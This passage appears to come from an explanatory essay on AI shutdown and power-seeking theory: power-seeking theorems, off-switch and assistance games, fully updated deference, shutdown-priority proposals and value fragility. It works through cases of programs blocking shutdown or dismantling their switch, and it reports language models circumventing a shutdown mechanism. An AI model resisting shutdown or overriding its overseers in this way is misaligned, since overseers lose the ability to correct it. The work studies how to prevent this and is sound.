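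Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of the highest reward per step the system can get from that state, excluding the state's own reward. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the program's power is 1/2 when it is off and 3/4 when it can choose among three routines. But the move that leads to more power isn't always optimal for most reward functions. In one of their examples, one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

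### Decision procedures that are not optimal

The swap argument also applies to systems that aren't optimal, as trained systems rarely are. A program that always chose the end state with the lowest reward would still block the command in 18 of the 24 versions. A program that picked the best end state 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time would be more likely to block than to comply in 18 versions as well.

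These programs are all retargetable, which means that reassigning their rewards changes what they choose. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theory to retargetable decision procedures in 2022. A program that complies regardless of its rewards is not retargetable, so the argument does not apply to it.

Whether the argument applies to trained systems depends on what goals training gives them. Turner and Tadepalli, quoted in Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals into a system. If so, most settings would produce a system that tends to seek power. Thorstad replies that this claim goes well beyond what they proved and needs its own argument.

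### Random utilities over outcomes

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumption that objectives are sums of rewards. His agents maximise the expected utility of a final outcome, and there are at least three possible outcomes. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, he draws its utility function from a distribution that meets three conditions:

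- Symmetry: swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is.
- Regularity: the distribution gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, however small.
- Non-uniformity: the chance that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities are independent. A position's power depends on the set of lotteries the agent can bring about from it. He compares these sets in four ways and proves results about how agents choose between two positions. The results hold for any distribution of utilities that meets the conditions.

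| What the stronger position offers | How often random agents choose it |
|---|---|
| Everything the weaker one offers, and more | More than half the time |
| Everything the weaker one offers, with room to shift probability in any direction | Almost always |
| A copy of the weaker one with the outcomes relabelled, and more | At least half the time |
| A relabelled copy, with room to shift probability in any direction | More than half the time |

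The second row gives the strongest result because the stronger position lets an agent take its favourite lottery from the weaker one and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The agent will therefore accept some small risk to reach the stronger position. If a surviving agent could always get the results of its own destruction by doing nothing, survival would offer everything that destruction does, and usually more. Extra information has a similar advantage, since the agent can ignore it. But Tarsney concedes that one real option rarely includes everything another offers, because most choices give something up.

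He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which position random agents will favour. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. Another lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others. The table gives the expected utilities for two kinds of agent.

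| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent prefers to rule out the bad outcome, and the demanding one prefers to boost the good outcome. A symmetric distribution could produce agents that are almost all of the first kind or almost all of the second. Predicting which position random agents are more likely to choose therefore requires knowing something about their goals.

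The gap matters less as power becomes nearly absolute. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no agent can do better from another position. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because expected utility changes gradually with the available lotteries. Suppose an agent could give any outcome a 97% chance, with 1% for each of the others. The demanding agent would get 0.97, far more than the 1/2 it gets from boosting. The easily pleased agent would get 0.99, slightly less than the 1 it gets by ruling out the bad outcome. Tarsney makes the same exception for agents that already have very good prospects, and another for cases where seeking power has large downsides.

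Predictions about future AI systems therefore depend partly on what those systems could achieve. If a system had a realistic chance of near-absolute power, Tarsney's results would be informative about it even if its goals were unknown. They would be much less informative about systems with many competitors, where grabbing power is risky. Power in his sense also need not come at anyone's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping, each has absolute power over the order.

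### Which means random desires favour

Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources as means to many different goals. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow asks which of these would attract an agent with random desires. In Gallow's model, an observer expects every possible world to satisfy the agent equally well, and learning how much the agent likes one world reveals nothing about how much it likes the others.

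He finds that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its current desires, and to make choices that allow more choices later. Only the second of these tendencies is on Bostrom's list. To illustrate the third, suppose the agent is offered ten prizes, one a day, and can take only one. It has ten possible plans, one for each prize, and it takes the first prize under only one of them. So if every plan leaves equally little to chance, it waits on the first day nine times in ten. The scheduling program blocks its shutdown command for the same reason.

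Wanting more choices isn't the same as wanting to survive, though. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with safety, so an agent that picks a plan and sticks to it is more likely to risk its life than to take the safe option.

On technology and resources, Gallow relies on a proof that random desires are equally likely to favour either of two plans. A reader correctly objected in the comments that the relevant question is whether most of the best plans start with the same step. In the shutdown example, complying is as likely to beat any one of the three routines as to lose to it, but blocking is still the best first move three times in four.

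Gallow had argued that better technology may create more plans, which counts in its favour, but may also make the future harder to predict, which counts against it. The reader proposed a predictable environment in which better technology makes each action more effective without adding actions, so neither effect applies. Gallow's equal-odds theorem does not rule out convergence on technology in such a case. He could still be right that there is no general bias towards technology or resources, since the reader sketched an example rather than proving a theorem.

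Tarsney and Gallow disagree about survival partly because they use different families of objectives. In Tarsney's model, different choices can lead to the same outcome, so one position can offer every outcome that another does. Gallow lets the agent care about the choice itself, so surviving and then doing nothing is a different outcome from being destroyed, even if the rest of the world is the same. Survival therefore doesn't offer every outcome that destruction does. Neither family is obviously right for an AI system, which might care only about which operations take place or might have learned to value obeying instructions for its own sake.

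### Designers do not draw objectives at random

Thorstad's main complaint is what he calls designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the systems, but what matters is what happens after those people have made their choices. In his analogy, a person can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most random permutations of the true moral values of these acts would favour something other than helping, but that gives no reason to expect a person with even modest morals to harm her.

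The size of the majority doesn't answer this objection. To get a program that complies, the hospital's designers have to avoid 18 of the 24 versions of its reward function, which takes only two correct yes-or-no decisions. With 1,000 routines, it takes about ten. Designers make many more decisions than that. If those decisions determine the system's goals, a large majority of bad objectives is weak evidence that the designers will end up with a bad one.

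Thorstad also argues that the count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose engineers replace "off" with nine harmless states in which the program counts sheep, and the program can move freely among them but never leave. Complying now leads to nine of the twelve end states, so with independent rewards the program complies three times in four. Thorstad calls such a network of states Dreamland. If a sophisticated system would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, counting states doesn't predict its behaviour, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown. If it really would prefer Dreamland, designers can easily get it to comply by adding Dreamland.

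His other challenges concern the step from the theorems to catastrophe:

- Avoiding shutdown or keeping options open is much less than disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.
- The models treat systems as clever enough to overpower humanity but use reinforcement learning to represent how they think, which he considers too simple even for human thought.
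- They leave out moral understanding and motivation, although existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments.

These objections are strongest against using the theorems alone to predict disaster. Turner and colleagues state that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, and Tarsney doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophe. The bank example shows that other values can outweigh the usefulness of power, even though power is still useful. A prediction must therefore account for how much a system wants power and what it would give up to get it. Tarsney leaves those quantities for future work.

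### When training misses its target

The main reply to designer neutrality is that designers choose a system's goals only indirectly, through training data and rewards, and the resulting goals may differ from what they wanted in ways they can't foresee. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney argues that if seeking power serves most goals, and nobody can reliably check a system's goals before deployment, designers shouldn't be extremely confident that training has removed the tendency to seek it. He adds that it is unclear whether it will be hard to align AI agents well enough to remove such tendencies reliably.

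This reply has some force, but a failed attempt still isn't a random draw. A program trained to schedule operations would probably acquire goals related to scheduling, even if they were the wrong ones. These goals could be more or less dangerous than random ones. For example, if the program learned to maximise the number of completed operations, it would have a reason to block the shutdown command, because it completes none while it is off. If it learned to please its supervisors, it might comply. These predictions depend on the particular mistake, not on how many other reward functions favour blocking.

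Turner came to doubt that the theorems apply to trained systems in the way he had suggested. In an early exchange, a critic argued that studying optimal policies was misguided because the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. The critic added that training might produce systems that follow rules well but plan badly. Such systems could earn high rewards under almost any reward function without ever seeking power. Turner disagreed at the time because he thought understanding optimal behaviour was a sensible first step towards understanding real behaviour.

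Turner later wrote that the critic had been right and that he had made a serious error by not listening. He now rejects the assumption that a reward function specifies a trained system's goal. In his view, rewards strengthen or weaken parts of the system during training, and the system need not end up with reward as its goal. He still thinks the theorems are informative about a system that plans using its own internal utility function. But applying them to such a system requires knowing which utility functions training tends to produce, and the theorems don't establish that.

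### How to read a result about most objectives

A reader can test any such theorem by asking which family of objectives it covers, what measure it uses to count or weight them, and how the actual objective was selected. The last answer matters most when the selection process has little in common with the measure.

Suppose a supplier tells the hospital that its program performs well under 99% of 10,000 objectives. The family is the set of weighted sums of the hospital's three scores, and the measure gives every objective on the list equal weight. If the hospital had drawn its objective from the list at random, the program would have a 1% chance of failing. More generally, if the hospital's way of choosing makes no objective more than k times as likely as a random draw would, then:

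P(the program fails) ≤ k × 1%

The 100 exceptions together have a 1% chance under a random draw, and the hospital's process multiplies that by at most k. If the hospital leans only slightly towards some objectives, with k at 3, its chance of choosing an exception is at most 3%. But suppose the board chose its objective because the board cares unusually strongly about the worst off, and the 100 exceptions are the objectives that give the worst off the most weight. Then k could be 100 or more, and the supplier's figure would guarantee nothing. The engineers would have to test the program on the board's own objective, or on others chosen for the same reason.

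## Asking and deferring to people while the objective is uncertain

Engineers can test a program on the board's objective only if the board can state it. If the board can't, the program can still ask the board before doing anything important, and each answer is evidence about the objective. Whether a program that pursues the board's objective will ask and accept the answer depends on how much it already knows about the objective and how reliable the board is.

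### Assistance games

An assistance game models a machine that helps a person whose objective it has to learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a version in which the person and the machine always receive the same reward. The reward function has a fixed parameter, θ. Only the person observes θ, but both know how likely each value was at the start. Because they share the reward, the person has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn. In the hospital, θ could be the board's weights on years of life, patients treated and priority to the worst off. The board would recognise a good decision even if it couldn't write those weights down.

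What the machine should infer from a person's action depends on what that person would have done under other objectives. Suppose the head scheduler books an urgent heart patient. The machine learns nothing about the board's weights if she would have done so whatever they were, but it learns that years of life matter most if she would have done so only in that case. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence on the person's whole policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

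### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision. A machine can act immediately, bypassing human control; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer by proposing the action and letting a person either approve it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the scheduling program is considering turning the cataract theatre into a second heart theatre. It has 70% credence that the change is worth 40 points by the board's objective and 30% credence that it is worth −60. If the board always judges correctly, the program's options are worth:

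acting: 0.7·40 + 0.3·(−60) = 10
deferring: 0.7·40 + 0.3·0 = 28

Deferring is worth 18 points more because the board blocks the change whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who never errs is at least as good as the alternatives, and strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The averaging result, which lets a program replace its uncertainty with one mean objective, doesn't apply here because the program can still learn from the person's answer. But the answer is informative only if it depends on the action's value. If a power cut had a 50% chance of stopping the program regardless of that value, waiting would be worth 5 points, less than acting.

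Now suppose the board gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the change is good or bad:

deferring: 0.7·(1 − e)·40 + 0.3·e·(−60) = 28 − 46e

This is above 10 when e is below about 39%. Acting can be the better choice only if the board sometimes refuses good changes. A board that approved every change, good or bad, would leave the program with 10 points, the same as acting.

A fixed error rate is a crude assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use the common model of human error in which mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. If U is the action's value:

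P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 20, the board approves the good change 88% of the time and the bad one 5% of the time, and deferring is worth 23.8. When the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that deferring beats the best alternative by:

σ²·s − |μ|·c

Here s is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U, and c is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. More uncertainty therefore favours deferring, as long as better actions are more likely to be approved. By contrast, a car driving a toddler to preschool has no uncertainty about what it should do, and the child is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

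Designers could encourage deference by making a machine less certain than its evidence justifies. In simulations, this reduced the value the machine produced, and the loss was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

As the program learns more about the objective, it has less reason to defer to people. The table shows how its choice changes as it becomes more certain that the heart theatre is a good idea.

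| Credence that the change is good | Acting | Deferring to a board that never errs | Deferring pays while errors are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 28 | 39% |
| 90% | 30 | 36 | 14% |
| 98% | 38 | 39.2 | 3% |
| 99.9% | 39.9 | 39.96 | 0.15% |

AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the program has learned all it can about the board's objective, a refusal looks more like a mistake by the board than a sign of harm. If the program is 98% confident that a change is good and the board errs 5% of the time, a refusal lowers the program's confidence to 72%. The change would still be worth about 12 points on average, so the program does better by not giving the board a veto.

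This causes no harm if the program has learned the right objective. But the board needs the off switch most when the program is confident in the wrong objective, which is also when the program has the least reason to leave the switch alone.

The program may also have other ways to learn. If the board errs 10% of the time, deferring at 70% credence that the change is good is worth 23.4. If old records would reveal for certain whether the change was good, the program could get 28 by disabling its switch, reading the records and then deciding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited because it makes the person's decision the only source of information about the objective.

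*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that receives an order from a person at each of many steps, estimates the objective from all the orders so far, and takes whichever action is best under that estimate. The paper proves that the best possible machine follows every order only if the person never gives a bad one. As its estimate approaches the true objective, the machine comes to obey only orders that are in fact best. In the paper's simulations, obedience fell over time while the machine's advantage over a fully obedient one grew. The advantage was eventually larger with less reliable people, but it took longer to appear because their orders were poorer evidence of the objective.

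*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over this behaviour, which Milli and colleagues consider a feature and the researcher Ryan Carey considers a bug. Much of the disagreement is about whether the machine's family of objectives will contain the right one.

### When the family leaves out the intended objective

A program can disobey from the start if its family of objectives is too narrow. Milli and colleagues show that the kind of machine they study carries out an order only if the ordered action is best under some objective in its family. Suppose the scheduling program considers only weighted sums of the hospital's three scores. If the board orders plan B, which is not the best plan under any set of weights, the program will choose another plan, even if the board repeats the order many times.

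Milli and colleagues found that machines missing a relevant feature were less obedient than they should have been, and machines with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient. They therefore recommend erring towards a richer model. They also favour maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the objective that makes the person's orders most probable. With a limit on the size of the weights, a machine using this method obeys the first order whenever any machine of the kind they study would. If it is about to disobey the first order, its family of objectives is probably missing something, and it can defer instead.

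*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a simple programming error can make a machine ignore the off switch. In a hospital version of Carey's example, a program chooses between a bold schedule and a cautious one. The bold schedule's value should be 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has mistyped the minus sign as a plus, so that the formula reads 2 + 52θ.

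| | Bold | Cautious | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value if θ is 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| True value if θ is 1 | −50 | 1 | 0 |
| Faulty value if θ is 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Faulty value if θ is 1 | 54 | 1 | 0 |

The faulty program is uncertain about θ, but it rates the bold schedule best for either value, so no order can change its choice, not even an order to shut down. With probability 5%, the program is faulty and θ is 1, which loses 50 points. Every other case is worth at most 2 points, so the average is at most 0.95·2 − 0.05·50 = −0.6, whatever the board does.

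Suppose the engineers instead hard-code the program to switch off on command. The board can order the cautious schedule and then shut the program down if it starts the bold one. This earns 1 point when the program works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But the protection fails if the program can reach the same result in a way the command can't stop, because the faulty program will do so.

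Carey considers two ways to remove this incentive. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but this makes even a correct program switch itself off, so it does nothing useful. The second is a reward for shutting down that exactly equals what the program would have received by continuing. This makes the program indifferent to the switch, but then trivial gains determine its choice, and it will take the switch apart if doing so frees a little computing power.

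Carey also thinks that testing the model first is not enough. Milli and colleagues suggested a trial period in which the machine follows every order and checks how well its model predicts those orders. If the scheduling program stores "postpone" and "cancel" as one action, it could predict the scheduler's postponements perfectly during the trial and pass the test, but then cancel operations whenever it chooses that action itself.

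Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately. It should work even if the family, the prior or the list of actions is wrong, and the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a module is feasible within assistance games but doesn't build one.

One reply is to identify the conditions that make an assistance-game system safe to switch off. *Human Control* (2023) proves that such a system always shuts down when a vigilant person would ask it to, provided that:

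- it can ensure its own shutdown;
- the person never requests shutdown when continuing would be better;
- it knows everything the person has observed, apart from one hidden factor that may influence the request;
- its own observations reveal that hidden factor.

The second condition rules out wrongful refusals, which were the only errors that made acting better than deferring in the heart-theatre example. A system that is nearly certain about the objective can therefore still defer, but only to a person who never stops it by mistake.

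### Learning is not the same as deferring

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) challenges the argument for deference even when the machine has the right family of values. The argument resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its credences by Bayes' rule. Neth questions both assumptions, as well as the one that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add for their guarantee, that the person's answer reveals their true preference.

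An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid information because the information could mislead it. Suppose, in a variation on the heart-theatre example, that doing nothing scores −80 if the hospital needs the second theatre. Acting scores −60 at worst, but asking scores −80 if the board wrongly refuses. A program that uses maximin therefore acts without asking. Yet if the program has 70% credence that the hospital needs the theatre, and the board errs 1% of the time, asking scores about 27 on average, compared with 10 for acting. Some rules for imprecise credences also lead agents to avoid information. Designers may have good reasons to use cautious rules, but they then lose the guarantee.

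Updating by Bayes' rule is also computationally intractable in general, so real systems will only approximate it. Neth adds that a sophisticated agent would know its own updating might go wrong. If it assigns that a nonzero probability, it should reject free information in some situations.

His most direct objection concerns misleading answers. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob's beliefs about the booking's value to her are uniform between −10 and 90, so booking is worth 40 on average. It is worth 45 on average if she wants the hotel and −5 if she doesn't. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, deferring is worth:

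0.9·(1 − ε)·45 + 0.1·ε·(−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

Rob should therefore book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. The error could come from a noisy microphone, a lie or self-deception.

This is consistent with Good's theorem, because a machine can value every piece of advice and still refuse to be bound by it. If ε is 2%, Rob loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer, since he can still book the hotel if she refuses. If he defers to her, he gives up that option, which lowers the expected value to about 39.7.

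Neth accepts that it is sensible for Rob to ignore an answer that is probably mistaken if Rob's prior is reasonable, but a strange prior could justify ignoring Alice when she is right. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify the right reward function. If deference depends on the prior, they have to specify the right prior instead, which may be just as hard.

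Neth concludes that attempts to prove AI beneficial face a dilemma. Strong assumptions give useful guarantees but may not hold for real systems, while weak ones are more likely to hold but prove little. He allows that an intermediate set of assumptions might exist. He sees no good reason to believe that machines will refuse to defer only extremely rarely, and a single refusal could be irreversible, but his argument doesn't show that they will usually refuse.

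### A signalling game

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon answer some of these objections with a fuller model. They criticise *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) for representing an irrational person as someone who minimises their own utility, and for leaving out how the machine learns. Their model builds on their results in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). The person sends the machine a set of comparisons between options, and the machine uses them to estimate the person's utility function and recommend a new option in place of the current one. The machine can then implement the new option, keep the current one or defer to the person.

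In this model, a boundedly rational person makes random errors when comparing the options' utilities. The results depend on whether the person makes these errors and whether the machine represents its uncertainty.

| | Machine without uncertainty | Machine with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal in some cases |

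The heart-theatre example shows why the program needs to be uncertain when people make mistakes. If it stores only the average value of the change, 10 points, and treats it as certain, deferring to a board that approves with probability q appears to be worth 10q. This is less than 10 unless approval is guaranteed, so the program never asks, even though asking is worth up to 28 under its full credences. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise against models that make only point predictions, as standard neural networks do.

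They tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 error-prone comparisons. The method that kept only a single best estimate never deferred. Three methods that represented uncertainty made similar decisions to one another, even though two of them used approximations. This partly answers Neth's point about computation, since rough updating was better than ignoring uncertainty. But the model doesn't restore the guarantee that Neth challenged, because when people err, an uncertain machine defers only if its uncertainty is large enough compared with their errors.

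The expected gain from asking also has to exceed the drawbacks. At 98% credence, asking even an infallible board gains the program only 1.2 points, so it won't ask if interrupting a meeting loses 2 points. If a machine has no uncertainty, any drawback stops it from asking, even when the person never errs.

Benavoli and colleagues address the worry about lying by proving that, with one person and one machine, the person does best by sending honest comparisons, because the machine is trying to maximise that person's utility. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out that people with different objectives may mislead a shared machine to get more of what they want. A surgeon, for example, might exaggerate the importance of heart operations. They study a game in which people first demonstrate their preferences by making real choices, so anyone who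 misleads the machine has to accept some worse outcomes at that stage. They explore how far this discourages deception.

Benavoli and colleagues leave open how machines should keep updating when the set of possible situations changes. They also accept that their guarantees can fail if the person and the machine have different beliefs about the world.

### Forced choices between incomparable options

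People can also look irrational when they aren't. Suppose the board has to choose between plan A, which scores 100 on years and 0 on priority, and plan D, which scores 10 on years and 100 on priority. The board regards them as incomparable, but the engineers insist on an answer, so it picks a rough weight for years and gives the rest to priority. At one meeting the weight for years is 0.5, and D wins by 55 to 50. At the next it is 0.55, and A wins by 55 to 50.5.

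If the program assumes the board has a single ranking, it will treat the reversal as an error. But the board isn't confused, since it would always choose a plan that was better on both scores. Benavoli and colleagues prove that in a model like this one, where the weights vary, a fully rational person appears boundedly rational. A machine that doesn't represent uncertainty then never defers to that person.

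They see the same flaw in the data used to align language models, because people usually have to pick one of two answers. They propose letting people report that two options are incomparable, and having the machine learn several utility functions instead of one.

With several functions, they prove that no alternative is better than deferring to a rational person. This is weaker than the single-function result, in which deferring to such a person is optimal. If the heart theatre adds years of life but reduces priority to the worst off, the program may be unable to rank acting against asking. Benavoli and colleagues add a rule that the machine takes no action in such cases, which the preferences themselves don't require.

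### Giving shutdown strict priority

Benavoli and colleagues also consider a machine that receives an explicit command to shut down or stay on. They describe an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave language models several tasks and warned them that they would be shut down before finishing. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented the shutdown mechanism. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence, than when it was in the user's prompt.

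Benavoli and colleagues want the machine to obey whether it is commanded to be on or off, and they want its preference about shutdown to be independent of its preferences about its task. Independence implies that its utility is a sum of two parts, one for being on or off and one for the task. If the first part always favours being on, the machine will resist shutdown, and if it always favours being off, the machine will shut itself down. The first part therefore has to depend on the command. A machine may fail to learn this dependence from examples of people's preferences if the data doesn't record which command they had given, so Benavoli and colleagues suggest building in the first part and learning only the part about the task.

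A fixed bonus for obedience is not enough. Suppose obeying is worth 150 points and running the theatres is worth 100 points a week. The program will obey if defying the command would gain it one more week, but not if it would gain two. An infinite bonus would stop the program from comparing tasks, because every obedient option would be worth infinity. The proposed alternative is a lexicographic ordering that puts obedience first and the task second.

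Like other lexicographic orderings, this one violates continuity. If the program estimated that one more backup cable would raise the chance of a shutdown command reaching it by one in a billion, it would cancel any number of operations to install the cable. The problem doesn't arise in their model, because the machine only chooses to be on or off. They acknowledge that a strict rule against killing might stop a machine from driving at all, but argue that shutdown is more manageable because the command is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. They leave open how to build such a system. Carey's warning still applies, because the priority doesn't protect anyone if an error elsewhere makes the machine misread the command.

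### No preference between longer and shorter runs

Thornley's approach doesn't depend on the machine being uncertain. *The shutdown problem* proves that agents which meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. In Benavoli and colleagues' summary, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to keep it that way, and an agent that discriminates well enough to be useful will often have a preference about the button.

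Thornley proposes removing that preference. The agent would have preferences between trajectories (complete courses of events up to shutdown) of the same length, but not between trajectories of different lengths. This would make its preferences incomplete, which is why the replies to the money pump matter here.

When the length is uncertain, the agent can apply this idea by comparing its options separately for each possible length. Suppose the scheduling program will run for either one week or four. Disabling the button makes a long run more likely but uses theatre time.

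| | Operations in a one-week run | Operations in a four-week run | Chance of a four-week run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 20 | 80 | 50% |
| Disable the button | 18 | 78 | 90% |

A program that maximises the expected number of operations will disable the button, because doing so raises that number from 50 to 72. A program that compares runs of the same length will leave the button alone, because disabling it means two fewer operations in either case. Being certain of its objective also gives this second program no reason to resist shutdown, so it avoids the problem of fully updated deference. Unlike a program that gives obedience strict priority, it won't sacrifice operations to make shutdown more reliable.

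The proposal has the same weakness that Carey found in indifference. The program would dismantle the button if doing so freed enough computing power for one extra operation in each run. The proposal therefore works only when resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off at every length.

Experiments since 2024 have explored whether training can produce such agents by giving an agent less reward when it keeps choosing the same length. If the agent then varies the length at random but still does well within each length, its behaviour fits the proposal. This would be encouraging, but an agent can learn to randomise in training and still prefer some lengths in new environments. A stronger test would offer the agent a way to avoid shutdown that it had never met in training and that required giving up some reward.

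## How far an objective can be wrong and still be acceptable

Even a program that asks good questions will probably end up with an objective slightly different from the one its designers intended. Whether that matters depends on what they would accept. The hospital's board could set at least three standards:

- Free of disaster: the result avoids anything the board regards as intolerable.
- Better than the present: the result improves on what the hospital already does.
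- Close to the best: the result captures nearly all the value the hospital could achieve.

People who disagree about how much error is tolerable may simply have different standards in mind.

### Fragile values and adequate outcomes

In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argues that the set of acceptable objectives is very small, because the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom, the desire not to repeat itself. It would replay a single optimised experience until the end of time. Another mind values the feeling of discovery or friendship but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything or helped a friend. Yudkowsky thinks that leaving out a single value would be enough to ruin the future in more than one case, but not in every case.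 He says the full defence depends on his many earlier essays, and the examples alone illustrate the claim more than they prove it.

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines value fragility more broadly, as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. This covers misplaced emphasis as well as omissions. But two results can differ in important ways and both be acceptable, which is the view that Stuart Armstrong defends. He imagines an AI that maximises a mixture of two things a person might care about:

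U = q·(preferences satisfied) + (1 − q)·(pleasure)

Over the whole future, a weight q of 5% would lead to a very different world from a weight of 95%. At 5%, people would generally be happy and would get their way when it didn't make them unhappy. At 95%, they would get almost anything they chose unless it caused them enormous misery. Armstrong considers both worlds adequate, because neither resembles the disaster that would follow from maximising a random utility function. He warns against setting q near 0, where people are happy but their wishes count for nothing, or near 1, where they might get everything they choose and still be miserable.

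A critic asked why 5% isn't already too extreme. If satisfying preferences is the right objective and the low weight halves how well the AI does it, the critic argued, then by that objective the loss is as bad as a 50% risk of extinction. Armstrong conceded that his argument was rough, but replied that human preferences are too poorly defined for any exact weight to be the true one. He thinks the important thing is that each preference has some real influence on the future. The critic was measuring how far the outcome fell short of the best one, whereas Armstrong mainly wanted to avoid disaster.

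### Wrong weights and missing goods

In Yudkowsky's examples the objective leaves something out, while in Armstrong's it changes the weights. A calculation shows how different these errors can be. Suppose the hospital divides a budget of 100 between operations, x, and aftercare, y. Each is useless without the other, and the true value is √(x·y). The best split is 50 each, which gives a value of 50.

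Suppose the engineers know that the two goods should be multiplied together but get the weights wrong, so the program maximises x^w·y^(1−w). It will spend a share w of the budget on operations, which gives a true value of 100·√(w(1 − w)).

| Weight on operations | Operations and aftercare | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 and 50 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 70 and 30 | 45.8 |
| 0.9 | 90 and 10 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 99 and 1 | 9.9 |
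| 1 (aftercare omitted) | 100 and 0 | 0 |

Using weights of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of equal ones loses only 8% of the value, but leaving out aftercare loses all of it. The range of acceptable weights depends on the standard. Suppose a value below 5 is a disaster, the present arrangement is worth 20, and "close to the best" means at least 90% of the maximum.

| Standard | True value required | Acceptable weights on operations (approximate) |
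|---|---|---|
| Free of disaster | At least 5 | 0.003 to 0.997 |
| Better than the present | More than 20 | 0.04 to 0.96 |
| Close to the best | At least 45 | 0.28 to 0.72 |

An objective that omits aftercare fails all three.

Getting the form of the objective wrong can do as much damage as leaving something out. If the engineers keep the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 but add the goods together, every unit of money earns more points when spent on operations, so the program spends nothing on aftercare and the true value is 0. Armstrong's mixture is also a sum, so it produces a compromise only if each part has diminishing returns. With 0.7·√x + 0.3·√y, for instance, the program spends about 84 on operations and 16 on aftercare, which is worth 36. Armstrong suggests that a smoothed minimum might work better than a weighted sum. In this example, maximising the smaller of x and y gives the best split.

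The LessWrong post *On the fragility of values* considers an AI that maximises the right objective, U, plus an unwanted extra, W. If W always lies between 0 and 1, the AI can lose at most one point of U, for the same reason that a guarantee weakens only slightly when the intended objective is close to a member of the family. The result will still be good if one point of U matters little. The post concludes that values are reasonably robust once someone has fully specified them, but fragile while someone is still defining them. Omitting aftercare takes only a small edit to the formula, but it raises the score of the 100 and 0 split from 0 to 100.

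A reader replied that leaving something out of an objective can be harmless, because a system may produce a lot of it without aiming to. For example, the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide, although nobody is trying to maximise it. Likewise, if the hospital rewarded its program for each patient who recovered, the program would pay for aftercare without being told to.

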